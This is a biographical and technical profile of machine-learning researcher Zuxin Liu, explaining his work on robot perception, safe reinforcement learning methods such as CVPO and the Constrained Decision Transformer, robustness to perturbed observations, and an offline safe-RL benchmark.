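# Zuxin Liu: career and research, from safe reinforcement learning at Carnegie Mellon to language-model agents at Salesforce

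## Education, employers and the problem he set out to solve

Zuxin Liu is a machine-learning researcher. At Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, he worked with the engineer Ding Zhao on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn high total reward. He focused mainly on keeping such agents within a safety limit. He then joined Salesforce AI Research, the research arm of the business-software company, where he trained large language models to act through software tools. The csauthors.net page *Zuxin Liu* lists at least 65 papers by him from 2018 to 2025, though it often lists a preprint and its conference version separately.

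### Robot perception, 2018

Liu's earliest papers are about how a machine determines where it is and what surrounds it. In September 2018 he was at Beihang University in Beijing, in the School of Instrumentation Science and Opto-electronics Engineering, according to the title page of *DS-SLAM* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). He is the paper's second author, after Chao Yu of Tsinghua University. *DS-SLAM* addresses simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map from its camera images while estimating its own position on that map. Most SLAM systems of the time assumed a motionless scene, so if a person walked past, they could mistake the person's movement for their own and lose their position.

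The group started from ORB-SLAM2, an established system that tracks distinctive points from one camera frame to the next, and added two checks. The first is geometric. The software matches points across two frames, estimates how the camera moved, and calculates a line in the new frame on which each point should lie if it has stayed still. A point too far from its line counts as moving. The second check uses SegNet, a neural network that labels each pixel by the kind of object it belongs to. If enough moving points fall inside the outline of a person, DS-SLAM discards every point on that person before it computes the robot's position; otherwise it keeps them.

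Yu and colleagues report that DS-SLAM estimated its path about ten times more accurately than ORB-SLAM2 on public recordings that include people walking back and forth. They also ran the system on a small wheeled robot. The tests covered only part of the general problem, because people represented all moving objects and the network could recognise only 20 classes of object. Four years later, *Visual SLAM* (2022), a survey of the field, described DS-SLAM among the systems built for changing scenes.

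In another paper from the same month, *Where Should We Place LiDARs on the Autonomous Vehicle?*, Liu, Arief and Zhao (2018) asked how to mount laser scanners on a self-driving car when one 16-beam unit cost almost $8,000. Liu, the first author, was already working with Zhao but still gave his Beihang address; the other two were in CMU's Department of Mechanical Engineering. The laser beams divide the space around the car into pockets, where a stationary object can sit without any beam touching it. Liu, Arief and Zhao therefore looked for the arrangement that makes the largest pocket as small as possible. They measured size by the ratio of a pocket's volume to its surface area, which is easier to compute than the largest sphere that would fit inside. They then searched for good layouts of one to four scanners with an algorithm modelled on foraging bees.

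### Carnegie Mellon and the Safe AI Lab

Zuxin Liu's author page at Salesforce lists a master's degree and a PhD from CMU, where he concentrated on machine learning and embodied agents, meaning agents with a physical or simulated body. He was in Pittsburgh by July 2020. *MAPPER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on steering fleets of warehouse robots, lists him in Mechanical Engineering alongside Zhao. Zhao co-authored every paper from 2020 to the end of 2023 on Liu's page in dblp, the main computer-science bibliography.

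Zhao directs the CMU Safe AI Lab, and his home department is mechanical engineering. His doctorate at the University of Michigan was on faster ways to evaluate automated vehicles. According to the CMU Robotics Institute, he wants AI to be robust, safe, able to generalise, explainable and verifiable so that people can deploy it safely on pressing problems, and he has worked with companies including Ford, Uber, Bosch, Toyota and Google Brain. The lab divides its research into four projects: agents that cope with unfamiliar environments; decisions under "critical constraints", which is the closest match to Liu's doctoral subject; simulation by generative AI where data are scarce; and applications in transport and healthcare. The lab also aims to train 10 future professors, 100 industry professionals and 1,000 classroom students over the decade.

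Liu's paper titles on dblp show his turn to safety, with the first mention of safe reinforcement learning in October 2020. He published a first-author paper on the subject at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, and three more at ICML and its sister conference ICLR in 2023. One of his two GitHub profiles also lists summers at the drone maker DJI, the self-driving company Nuro and the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services.

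### Salesforce AI Research, and after

dblp lists Liu's first two papers with the Salesforce group, *AgentOhana* and *AgentLite*, in February 2024. He was a middle author on both. They are about language-model agents, which are large language models that act over several steps, for example by calling software tools or asking a user questions. By June 2024 his second GitHub profile listed him as a Research Scientist at Salesforce AI Research in Palo Alto. He continued to publish on safe RL and robot learning during 2024, with several papers that year.

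He appears to have left Salesforce since. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) lists Salesforce as Liu's affiliation, and a note on its first page says he contributed "while at Salesforce AI Research". Authors usually add such a note when a colleague has changed jobs before the work is published.

Salesforce's author page still listed him as a Research Scientist in July 2026. The note is probably the better guide, because somebody had to write it deliberately, while company author pages often stay up after someone leaves. Two other sources don't settle where he works. His profile on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data, named no employer in June 2026. His ACL Anthology page lists a 2026 conference paper with the Salesforce group, *UserRL*, but a preprint of that name had already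 appeared in September 2025.

The record does not include his bachelor's degree, the dates of his CMU degrees, the department that granted his doctorate, his thesis title and committee, or his employer after Salesforce. The Beihang address is consistent with an undergraduate degree there but does not prove that he earned one.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

*MAPPER* handles safety in the usual way, as part of the reward, which is the approach Liu's doctoral work set out to change. Each robot moves on a grid and at every step either goes to one of eight neighbouring squares or waits. It chooses using a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation. The policy is a neural network, as is common, and training adjusts it to increase the expected total reward.

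Liu and colleagues set the reward by hand. A robot earned 30 points for reaching the goal and lost 5 for each collision, 0.1 for each move and 0.5 for each wait, with smaller corrections for dithering and for straying from a planned path. A robot that hit two obstacles and then arrived still gained 20 points, minus the small deductions. A larger collision penalty would presumably make crashes rarer. But the penalty doesn't specify how many crashes the trained robots will have, and a warehouse owner is more likely to have a view on an acceptable number of crashes than on the right penalty.

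The alternative is to keep two accounts. Reward measures how well the agent does its task. Cost is a running count of unsafe events, kept apart from reward, and the designer sets a cost limit: the most that is allowed, on average, per episode, where an episode is one complete attempt at the task. Write R for the total reward of an episode, C for its total cost, d for the limit and E for an average over many episodes. The problem is then to find the policy that

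maximises E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. In Liu's papers, "safe RL" means RL methods for solving this constrained problem.

A small invented example shows most of the difficulty. A delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 30, or a slow route, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 5. Its average cost must not exceed 15, so it cannot always take the fast route. If it takes the fast route on a fraction p of its trips, its average cost is 5 + 25p and its average reward is 6 + 4p. The best policy is therefore partly random. It takes the fast route with probability 0.4, which brings the average cost to exactly 15 and the average reward to 7.6, compared with 6 for always taking the slow route.

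Suppose the designer goes back to a single score: the reward minus w times the cost, where w is a penalty weight. The fast route then scores 10 − 30w and the slow one 6 − 5w. The two are equal when w is 0.16.

| Penalty weight | Fast route scores | Slow route scores | What the robot does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.0 | 5.5 | Always takes the fast route | 30 |
| 0.16 | 5.2 | 5.2 | Has no preference | Anything from 5 to 30 |
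| 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Always takes the slow route | 5 |

A weight slightly below 0.16 produces a robot at double the limit, and a weight slightly above it produces one that leaves two thirds of its allowance unused. Even a weight of exactly 0.16 doesn't produce the 40% mix, because every mix then scores the same and something else has to pick the one that meets the limit.

The balancing weight of 0.16 is the reward the robot gives up, at the margin, for each unit by which the limit is tightened. If the limit rises from 15 to 16, the robot can take the fast route 44% of the time and earn 7.76, a gain of 0.16. But the weight depends on the task. If the fast route earned 12 instead of 10, the weight would rise to 0.24, while the limit of 15 and the 40% mix would stay the same. A person can therefore choose the limit in advance, which is the main argument for stating a limit and letting the algorithm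 find the weight.

Penalty weights can also work poorly outside robotics. Yao and colleagues tried one on language-model agents, subtracting w times the number of turns that needed the user's involvement from the task reward. Heavier weights reduced the demands on the user but could also make the agents worse at the task. The researchers attributed this largely to sparse rewards, which gave the agents too little signal to learn when a question was worth asking. This learning problem is separate from the arithmetic of the two routes. They eventually set the weight to zero and penalised specific unwanted behaviours instead, such as turning to the user twice in a row.

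The constrained version limits only the average cost, so it allows a bad episode if enough mild ones offset it. The robot that meets the limit of 15 still takes the fast route on two trips out of five, and each of those trips has a cost of 30. This may be fine for wear on a motor, but it plainly isn't for collisions with people unless the limit is close to zero. Limiting the average is also a weaker aim than that of the 2018 scanner paper, which targeted the worst blind pocket rather than the average one.

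The example is also far too easy because all four numbers are given. A real agent has to estimate reward and cost from its own trips while its policy keeps changing, and the direct way to find out that the fast route has a cost of 30 is to take it. Liu's doctoral papers address this with training methods that keep closer to the cost limit and with methods that learn from recordings of earlier trips, so that the agent doesn't have to make the dangerous ones itself.

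## Keeping a learning agent within a safety limit

Before Liu had a method for cost limits, he approached safety through indirect measures. In the 2018 scanner paper, he and his colleagues used the size of the blind pockets, which they found to be a fair guide to how often the scanners would detect an object. In *MAPPER*, Liu and colleagues split each warehouse robot's journey into short legs between waypoints and let every robot steer for itself. These robots reached their goals more often than robots using LRA*, a conventional route planner, or a version of PRIMAL, an earlier learning method. But the researchers acknowledged that in a complex environment a robot might still hit something to reach its goal, and they named safety-critical planning as the next topic to study.

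### Planning with a learned model

Liu's first method of this kind followed three months later, in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). The paper considers a robot that starts out knowing neither how its surroundings respond to its actions nor what counts as unsafe. At each step, the robot receives a 1 if it has broken a rule and a 0 otherwise. A car that sees only camera images is in a similar position, because nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a dangerous situation.

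The robot learns two models from its recorded steps. The first predicts what will happen next. It consists of four or five neural networks, each trained on 80% of the data, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is. The second is a classifier that predicts whether a situation is unsafe. Unsafe situations are rare, so a classifier could score well by labelling everything safe. To prevent this, the researchers stored safe and unsafe examples separately and capped the ratio between them.

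The robot then uses both models to plan. The cross-entropy method is a general search technique that draws random candidates, keeps the best few and centres the next draw on them. Liu and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Draw 500 random plans, each a sequence of eight actions.
2. Run every plan through every network. Take the average of the networks' predictions for reward, and the worst of them at each step for cost.
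3. Discard the plans that break the constraint and keep the 12 remaining plans with the highest reward. If no plan is safe, keep the 12 with the lowest cost.
4. Fit a new distribution to the plans kept, draw again, and repeat for about eight rounds at most.
5. Carry out the first action of the best plan, observe the result, and plan again from there.

One pessimistic network is therefore enough to rule out a plan. The third step also explains why the method does better than the same search with a large penalty for violations. Suppose the robot is close to a hazard and only five of its 500 plans are safe. A search with a penalty still keeps 12 plans, seven of them unsafe, and centres the next draw on the average of all 12, while the robust method keeps only the five safe plans.

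The tests used Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks, in which a robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazard zones and fragile vases. In the first 10,000 training steps, the robust method caused 16 violations on the easiest task, compared with 184 for the search with a penalty and 169 for a random search with the same penalty. On its worst task it caused 231, compared with 746 and 601. All three used the same learned models, so the difference comes from the search. The robust method earned slightly less reward than the others, as one would expect when the robot drives around hazards.

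Liu and colleagues also compared it with two methods that learn a policy without a model of the surroundings, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and TRPO-Lagrangian. Both caused several orders of magnitude more violations during training. On the easiest task, the model-based methods needed about 10,000 steps, including 5,000 random ones, while TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues describe this as 40 times more efficient, but their step counts give a factor of 400. Part of the advantage may come from easier input, because they replaced Safety Gym's simulated laser readings with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, which suit a learned model better.

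They accepted that an agent with no prior knowledge must break some rules early in training. They proposed training in simulation or from historical data, or using the method where a violation is merely undesirable, as when a tomato-picking robot bruises the fruit. They also wanted a better cost model, since theirs estimated risk only one step at a time.

### Constrained Variational Policy Optimization

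Liu's next method trained a policy network directly, without a model of the surroundings. Most safe RL methods of the time did this by adjusting a penalty weight during training, raising it while the cost was above the limit and lowering it while the cost was below. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) described several problems with this approach in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The mathematically ideal weight is infinite for a policy above the limit and zero for a policy below it. The outcome then depends on how fast the weight changes, and a poorly chosen rate makes training unstable. The policy also has to learn from a score that keeps changing, and there is little assurance that the policies produced during training are safe.

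Adjusting a weight also tends to waste experience. It relies on an accurate estimate of the current policy's cost, which favours "on-policy" training, where the agent learns only from fresh trials. "Off-policy" training reuses trials from earlier policies, which is especially important in safe RL because each new trial can add violations.

Their alternative, CVPO, splits every update into two steps. It first calculates what the agent should do in a batch of stored situations, then trains the policy network to do it. CVPO extends Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization, a 2018 method with no cost limit. Two of the seven authors worked at Nuro, where Liu spent a summer.

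The calculation needs two estimates for each situation s and action a. Qr(s,a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its current policy π, and Qc(s,a) is the corresponding future cost. Both give less weight to events further ahead. The target distribution, which states how often the agent should choose each action, is

q(a|s) = π(a|s) × exp[(Qr(s,a) − λQc(s,a)) / η] / Z(s).

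The formula starts from the current policy's probabilities and raises those of actions with high reward and low cost. Z(s) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The number λ is a penalty weight, so CVPO still uses one. A larger η keeps the target closer to the current policy, so the target favours the best actions less sharply.

The cost limit d enters through the choice of these two numbers. Let k be the furthest the target may move from the current policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. CVPO picks the λ and η, neither below zero, that minimise

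λd + ηk + η × E[log Z(s)],

where the average runs over the stored situations. When λ rises slightly, the first term rises in proportion to d, and the last term falls in proportion to the target's expected cost. The two effects cancel when that cost equals d. If the target is already below the limit without any penalty, λ is zero. The expression is convex, meaning that it has no false low points for a solver to get stuck in, so CVPO can solve for the weight afresh at each update instead of nudging it up and down.

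Choosing probabilities also removes the abrupt switch in the two-route example. If η is held at 1 and the starting policy is an even split, a weight of about 0.176 produces the 40% mix that meets the limit of 15. A slightly wrong weight of 0.18 still gives an average cost of 14.4.

In practice people set limits per episode, while Qc discounts future violations. Liu and colleagues converted the per-episode limit into a discounted one by assuming that violations are equally likely at every step. With their discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes about 2.5.

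The second step is supervised learning. The policy network with parameters θ learns to reproduce the target by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over actions drawn from q. This step does not use cost, and its only restriction is a second KL limit on how far the new network may move from the old one. If this limit is tighter than k and the old policy was safe, a safe target is still within reach at the next update, even after the worst possible fit. The network itself may exceed the safety limit before then. The guarantee also assumes that Qc is accurate, and the researchers named better cost estimates as important future work.

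They tested CVPO on five simulated tasks with ten training runs each. A car had to circle quickly without leaving a safe strip, and two kinds of robot had to reach goals among fixed or moving obstacles. They compared CVPO with three standard off-policy algorithms (SAC, DDPG and TD3), each with an adjusted penalty weight, and with the on-policy algorithms CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

CVPO kept closer to the limit than the off-policy methods. It reached the same reward as the on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer total violations, and its reward was comparable to TRPO's when TRPO was trained with no cost limit. Late in training, at least three quarters of CVPO's measured costs were below the limit. Liu and colleagues concluded that CVPO meets the constraint in each state rather than only on average. That seems too strong, since up to a quarter of the measurements could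 be above the limit. Without the KL limit in the second step, the agent could break the cost limit on one task and earned less reward on two others.

The researchers acknowledged that CVPO needs a lot of computation because it samples many actions and solves an optimisation problem at each update. They had also made the tasks easier to train on by shortening the episodes and, in the goal task, fixing the layout of goals and obstacles. They expected CVPO to need different settings and much longer training in the original Safety Gym, which generates a new layout for each episode.

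### CVPO in later comparisons

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reused the idea of a separate target distribution to train policies for cost limits that can change. Yan (2026), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, extended the idea to machines that must choose a mode and a continuous setting together, such as a hybrid car that selects engine or electric drive and then divides the power. The extension applies the same formula to both choices at once, with separate limits on how much each may change. It stayed within the cost limit in 10 of 12 combinations of task and limit, and earned the highest average reward in all 12. When Yan removed the cost term from the formula, eight of the 12 combinations went from within the limit to over it. Yan didn't test the 2022 version, which the paper describes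 as a method for continuous actions.

In November 2026, *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) compared CVPO directly with a new method, SAC-SGPC, and four older ones on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. The first author, Yifan Liu, is a different researcher from Zuxin Liu. SAC-SGPC adjusts a penalty weight but also corrects the policy during training. If it predicts that an action will exceed the limit, it searches for a safer action nearby and pulls the policy towards it.

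| Task | CVPO reward | CVPO cost | SAC-SGPC reward | SAC-SGPC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,659 | 10.7 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,988 | 19.2 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
| Hopper | 1,244 | 10.8 | 1,121 | 4.0 |
| Walker | 2,144 | 14.8 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 3,006 | 2.1 | 6,006 | 0.0 |
| Point robot, goal | 26.8 | 24.9 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| Car, goal | 34.3 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 32.4 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

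CVPO's average cost was within the limit on seven tasks and slightly over it on the eighth. The four older methods, which all adjust a penalty weight, each exceeded the limit on two to four tasks. So CVPO still stayed within the limit more often than the kind of method it was meant to improve on. But it did clearly worse than SAC-SGPC on the first five tasks, which involve running. It earned less reward on four of them, and only half as much with the humanoid.

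The navigation results are harder to judge. Yifan Liu and colleagues emphasise their method's lower costs, but the constrained problem gives no credit for going further below the limit, and CVPO got more reward on the two goal tasks while staying just within it. When four of the tasks were run with limits of 15 and 5, CVPO exceeded the limit in three of the eight cases and SAC-SGPC in none.

In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) prefer making a policy gradually safer to projecting it straight onto the set of safe policies, because early in training the agent doesn't yet know where the boundaries are. The objection applies to CVPO, especially while Qc is still poor, because CVPO's target has to satisfy the estimated limit in a single step. *SafeMPO* reports results comparable or superior to those of highly tuned rivals.

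CVPO is not among the baselines in some newer papers, such as *CSPO* (2026) and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which is also off-policy.

### Disturbed observations

All these tests gave the agent accurate observations. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when sensor error or a deliberate attack makes the observations slightly wrong. The environment itself doesn't change, but the agent chooses its actions based on the wrong observations.

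Earlier attacks on RL agents were designed to lower the reward. Liu and colleagues found that this often fails to make an agent unsafe, since an agent that performs badly may stay away from danger. They instead proposed a "maximum reward" attack, which picks the false reading, within a small distance of the true one, that leads the agent to the action with the highest expected reward.

This can break the cost limit because, in most non-trivial safe RL problems, some policies earn more reward than the best safe policy. The paper calls these policies "tempting". Every tempting policy must exceed the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best safe one. In the two-route example, any robot that averages more than 7.6 in reward must be over its limit. An agent with disturbed sensors still follows a policy, a rule that links real situations to actions. If the disturbance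 raises its reward above that of the best safe policy, the agent is following a tempting policy and must be over the limit.

The best safe policy is also fragile because it typically uses its whole allowance, so any extra cost puts it over the limit. A second attack exploits this by giving the agent the reading that leads to the highest expected cost. The reward attack is harder to notice, since an operator who watches only the agent's performance may see nothing wrong.

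The proposed defence trains the agent while an attacker disturbs its observations, and the agent must still earn reward and stay within the limit. The disturbance starts small and grows, because a strong attack early on could stop the agent from exploring. In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under the strongest cost attack will do so under any disturbance of the same size.

The experiments used a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run task they had to move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit, and in the Circle task they had to circle without leaving a safe zone. The base algorithm was PPO-Lagrangian, with five training runs and 50 test episodes for each. The table compares ordinary training with training against the reward attack. Rewards were measured with accurate observations, and costs with observations altered by that attack.

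| Task | Ordinary: reward | Ordinary: cost under attack | Defended: reward | Defended: cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 184.1 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 78.8 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, Run | 703 | 120.7 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 89.2 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 20.0 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 | 80.6 | 123 | 3.0 |

With accurate observations, the ordinary car in the Run task had a cost of 0.16. The attack raised its cost to 184 and its reward from 561 to 625. Training with random noise barely helped, leaving the cost at 183.9 under the same attack. The defence worked much better, but the agents lost between 11% and 49% of their reward when their observations were accurate. The attack wasn't always stealthy. On the drone's Circle task, it cut the reward from 707 to 122, which an operator would surely notice.

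The other algorithms the researchers attacked included CVPO, which also became unsafe. They designed their defence for on-policy methods and left an off-policy version, which CVPO would need, to future work. They also warned that attacking the agent throughout data collection could be too expensive for real robots, and that training might become unstable on complex problems.

### Changing tasks and the work with Mengdi Xu

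An agent can also fail because its task changes. Liu had worked on this problem in 2020 with Mengdi Xu, a colleague at CMU, in the NeurIPS paper *Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2020). Their agent isn't told when one task ends and another begins. It models its surroundings with Gaussian processes, statistical models that can learn from little data, and keeps a separate one for each kind of behaviour it has seen in them. At every step it checks whether the surroundings have started to behave differently.

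Keeping the models separate protects old knowledge when the agent learns something new, and stops learning on one task from interfering with another. To limit the collection's size, the method merges similar models and prunes others. Its main weakness is that Gaussian process calculations become intractable as the data grow in size and dimension. Xu and colleagues suggested neural replacements, and Liu's robust cross-entropy paper used groups of neural networks partly for the same reason.

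Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) brought these concerns together in a survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. Asterisks beside the names of Xu, Liu and Peide Huang probably indicate equal contributions. The survey defines a trustworthy agent by three abilities: handling uncertainty (robustness), satisfying constraints to avoid catastrophic failures (safety), and coping after deployment with situations it hasn't seen before (generalizability). The disturbed-observation study shows why it is useful to separate robustness from safety, since its ordinary agents satisfied their constraints until someone altered their observations.

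## Learning safe behaviour from recorded data

The training methods described so far, including CVPO, depend on trials in which the agent may break its cost limit. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a car on a public road can't learn from thousands of collisions. A correction system or a human supervisor could block dangerous actions during training, but Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this may be expensive because many RL methods need so many trials. They instead used offline RL, which learns a policy only from recorded data.

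However, a policy may choose actions that never occur in the recorded data, and no algorithm can reliably predict the results of such actions without further assumptions, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Safe episodes with high rewards can also be scarce, because the episodes with the highest rewards often break the limit. A policy that imitates every episode then copies the violations, while one that imitates only the safe episodes learns nothing from the skill shown in the others.

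Penalty weights also work less well offline, because the cost estimate they rely on comes from episodes recorded under other policies. If every reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the best action stays the same, but an error in the cost estimate does more damage. If the delivery robot with two routes and a cost limit of 15 uses an estimate of 20 for the fast route instead of the true 30, it will take that route on two trips out of three, and its true average cost will be almost 22. If the estimate is too high, the robot will take the route too rarely and lose reward.

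### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Liu and Zijian Guo, also of CMU, were equal first authors of the paper, which appeared at ICML in 2023. Their method, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), avoids the cost estimate by treating the task as prediction. It extends the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that applies the kind of neural network behind GPT models to recorded episodes. CDT describes each step of an episode by the reward still to come, the cost still to come, the situation and the action. The network takes in these items for the most recent steps and learns to predict the recorded action.

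After training, the user chooses the starting numbers, for example a reward of 80 and at most 10 violations. The agent carries out the network's action, and the software subtracts the resulting reward and violations from those numbers. If the first step earns 2 points and causes one violation, the next inputs are 78 and 9. The user can set a stricter limit by lowering the starting number of violations, without retraining the network, whereas a method that fits a penalty weight to one limit has to train again.

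The requested reward and the cost limit can conflict. Suppose the agent is asked to earn 80 points at a cost of 10 or less, but the best recorded episode within that limit earned 60 points at a cost of 8. The data doesn't show how to meet both targets, so the agent might miss the reward or break the limit. Liu and Guo added training examples that settle the conflict in favour of safety. In this case, they would copy the 60-point episode, raise all its reward labels by 20 and all its cost labels by 2, and leave its actions unchanged. The network then learns to respond to an impossible request with the best safe behaviour in the data. The software generates many such examples by choosing a random cost limit and a reward that is out of reach at that limit.

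A lucky episode with an unusually high reward and low cost could distort these examples. The researchers therefore filtered out isolated episodes and sampled from several good ones instead of always copying the best. They also made the policy random and gave it a small bonus for varied actions during training, to make it less likely to take actions outside the data.

They tested CDT on five of the Run and Circle tasks, with a cost limit of 10. In the table, reward is a percentage of the range in the data, and cost is a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 is unsafe. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a penalty weight to established offline methods, while CPQ and COptiDICE were designed for offline safe RL.

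| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| BEAR-Lag | 59.4 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 50.7 | 2.96 | 2 of 5 |

CDT earned more reward than imitating the safe episodes did on every task, and almost twice as much on the drone's Run task, so it did more than copy safe behaviour. A cost input alone wasn't enough to keep CDT within the limit. Without the added examples (third row), it broke the limit on all five tasks, with an average cost of 1.54. The bonus for varied actions made little difference.

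When Liu and colleagues changed the limit after training, CDT's cost rose and fell with the limit and stayed below it. CDT's cost levelled off for limits higher than any cost in the data.

They also proposed measuring a dataset's difficulty as the best reward among episodes within the limit minus the best reward among episodes at or above it. A negative value means that the highest-reward episodes are unsafe, which resembles the problem of "tempting" policies. To test the measure, they removed the high-reward unsafe episodes from the data for two tasks. The average cost of an ordinary Decision Transformer, which ignores safety, fell from 3.58 times the limit to 0.97 times. The measure can compare datasets only within a single task.

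CDT has no theoretical guarantee of safety, and it needs more computation than competing methods. It also needs a reading of reward and cost after every step, even in deployment. This limits its use, because a robot that can't detect its own violations can't update its remaining cost allowance.

### A benchmark of 38 tasks

Four months later, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison from five tasks, a narrow test, to 38. Liu and Zijian Guo were again equal first authors. A 2024 version appeared in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research*, according to the reference list of *V-OCBF* (2025), a later paper on safety filters.

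The tasks come from three simulators: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. The project has three code libraries:

- FSRL ("Fast Safe RL") contains online algorithms, including CVPO and CPO, which the researchers used to produce the data. They wrote it partly because some earlier public code, including a widely used version of CPO, performed poorly and had led other papers to report weak results.
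- DSRL ("Datasets for Safe RL") supplies the data, in the format of the standard offline RL collection D4RL with an added entry for cost.
- OSRL ("Offline Safe RL") contains the offline algorithms, including CDT and the rivals in the table above.

The researchers trained simulated agents on each task by trial and error while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, so the recorded behaviour ranges from timid to reckless. They then removed many episodes with similar reward and cost, which left more than 75,000. None of the data comes from the roads or factories where offline learning would be most useful. The researchers acknowledged this gap and invited others to contribute real-world data.

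DSRL also includes filters that make the data harder to learn from. One reduces the number of episodes, and another removes episodes in a chosen range of reward and cost, such as the best safe ones. A third falsely labels some dangerous episodes as having high reward and low cost, to imitate faulty records.

For a policy with average reward R and average cost C, under a limit d, the scores are

reward score = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin) and cost score = C / d.

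Rmin and Rmax are the lowest and highest episode rewards recorded for the task. Each algorithm ran with three limits (20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium; 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere) and three random seeds, and the published score is the average. The table gives the reward score followed by the cost score.

| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
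| Imitation of safe episodes only | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

CDT did much worse here than in its own paper. It stayed within the limit on the same five tasks as before, but exceeded it on 15 of the 29 tasks in the first two simulators. Imitation of safe episodes exceeded the limit on only six of those 29, although it usually earned less reward. Liu and colleagues rank safety above reward, and by that standard imitation was better, although they present CDT as the more balanced choice.

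CPQ was especially erratic. On one task its cost was 12.5 times the limit, while in the driving simulator it was so cautious that it earned almost no reward. The researchers attributed this to errors in the estimated cost. Most algorithms became safer with more data, and CDT still performed well with fewer episodes.

Averaging the score over three limits can hide a violation. A policy with a constant cost of 34 scores 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43 against limits of 20, 40 and 80. The average is 0.99, so the policy counts as safe even though its cost is far over the strictest limit. This probably happened on the task PointGoal1 with the policy trained to imitate all episodes. That policy ignores the limit, so its score of 0.95 implies a cost of about 33. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reports a measured cost of 37 for the same kind of policy on that task.

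### What later users found

Haroon and Fleming also retested CDT, using one limit per task. It exceeded the limit on eight navigation tasks, even when they set its target cost as low as a fifth of the limit. The 2023 comparison had found CDT over the limit on the same eight tasks. So on these tasks a user can't make CDT safe just by lowering the target cost, which undermines its main advantage.

The fault seems to lie partly in the training data. Haroon and Fleming trained a model on comparisons of short clips to score episodes for safety, then used 200 yes-or-no labels to choose a cut-off. When the procedure certifies a selection, it aims to ensure with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of the chosen episodes are unsafe. This guarantee does not extend to a policy trained on those episodes. CDT became safe when they trained it on certified selections. A policy that simply imitated the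 episodes their method chose stayed within the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, the same number as one that imitated the truly safe episodes.

More broadly, they object that the benchmark supplies a cost for every recorded step. In practice, someone has to write the rule that assigns those costs, which may be the hardest part. Other researchers have also used the data to study learning with less information. *OSIL* (2026) learns from a few examples of unwanted behaviour and many unlabelled episodes, and uses a CDT with full reward and cost labels as its reference for good performance. *SafeMIL* (2025) does much the same with COptiDICE as the reference.

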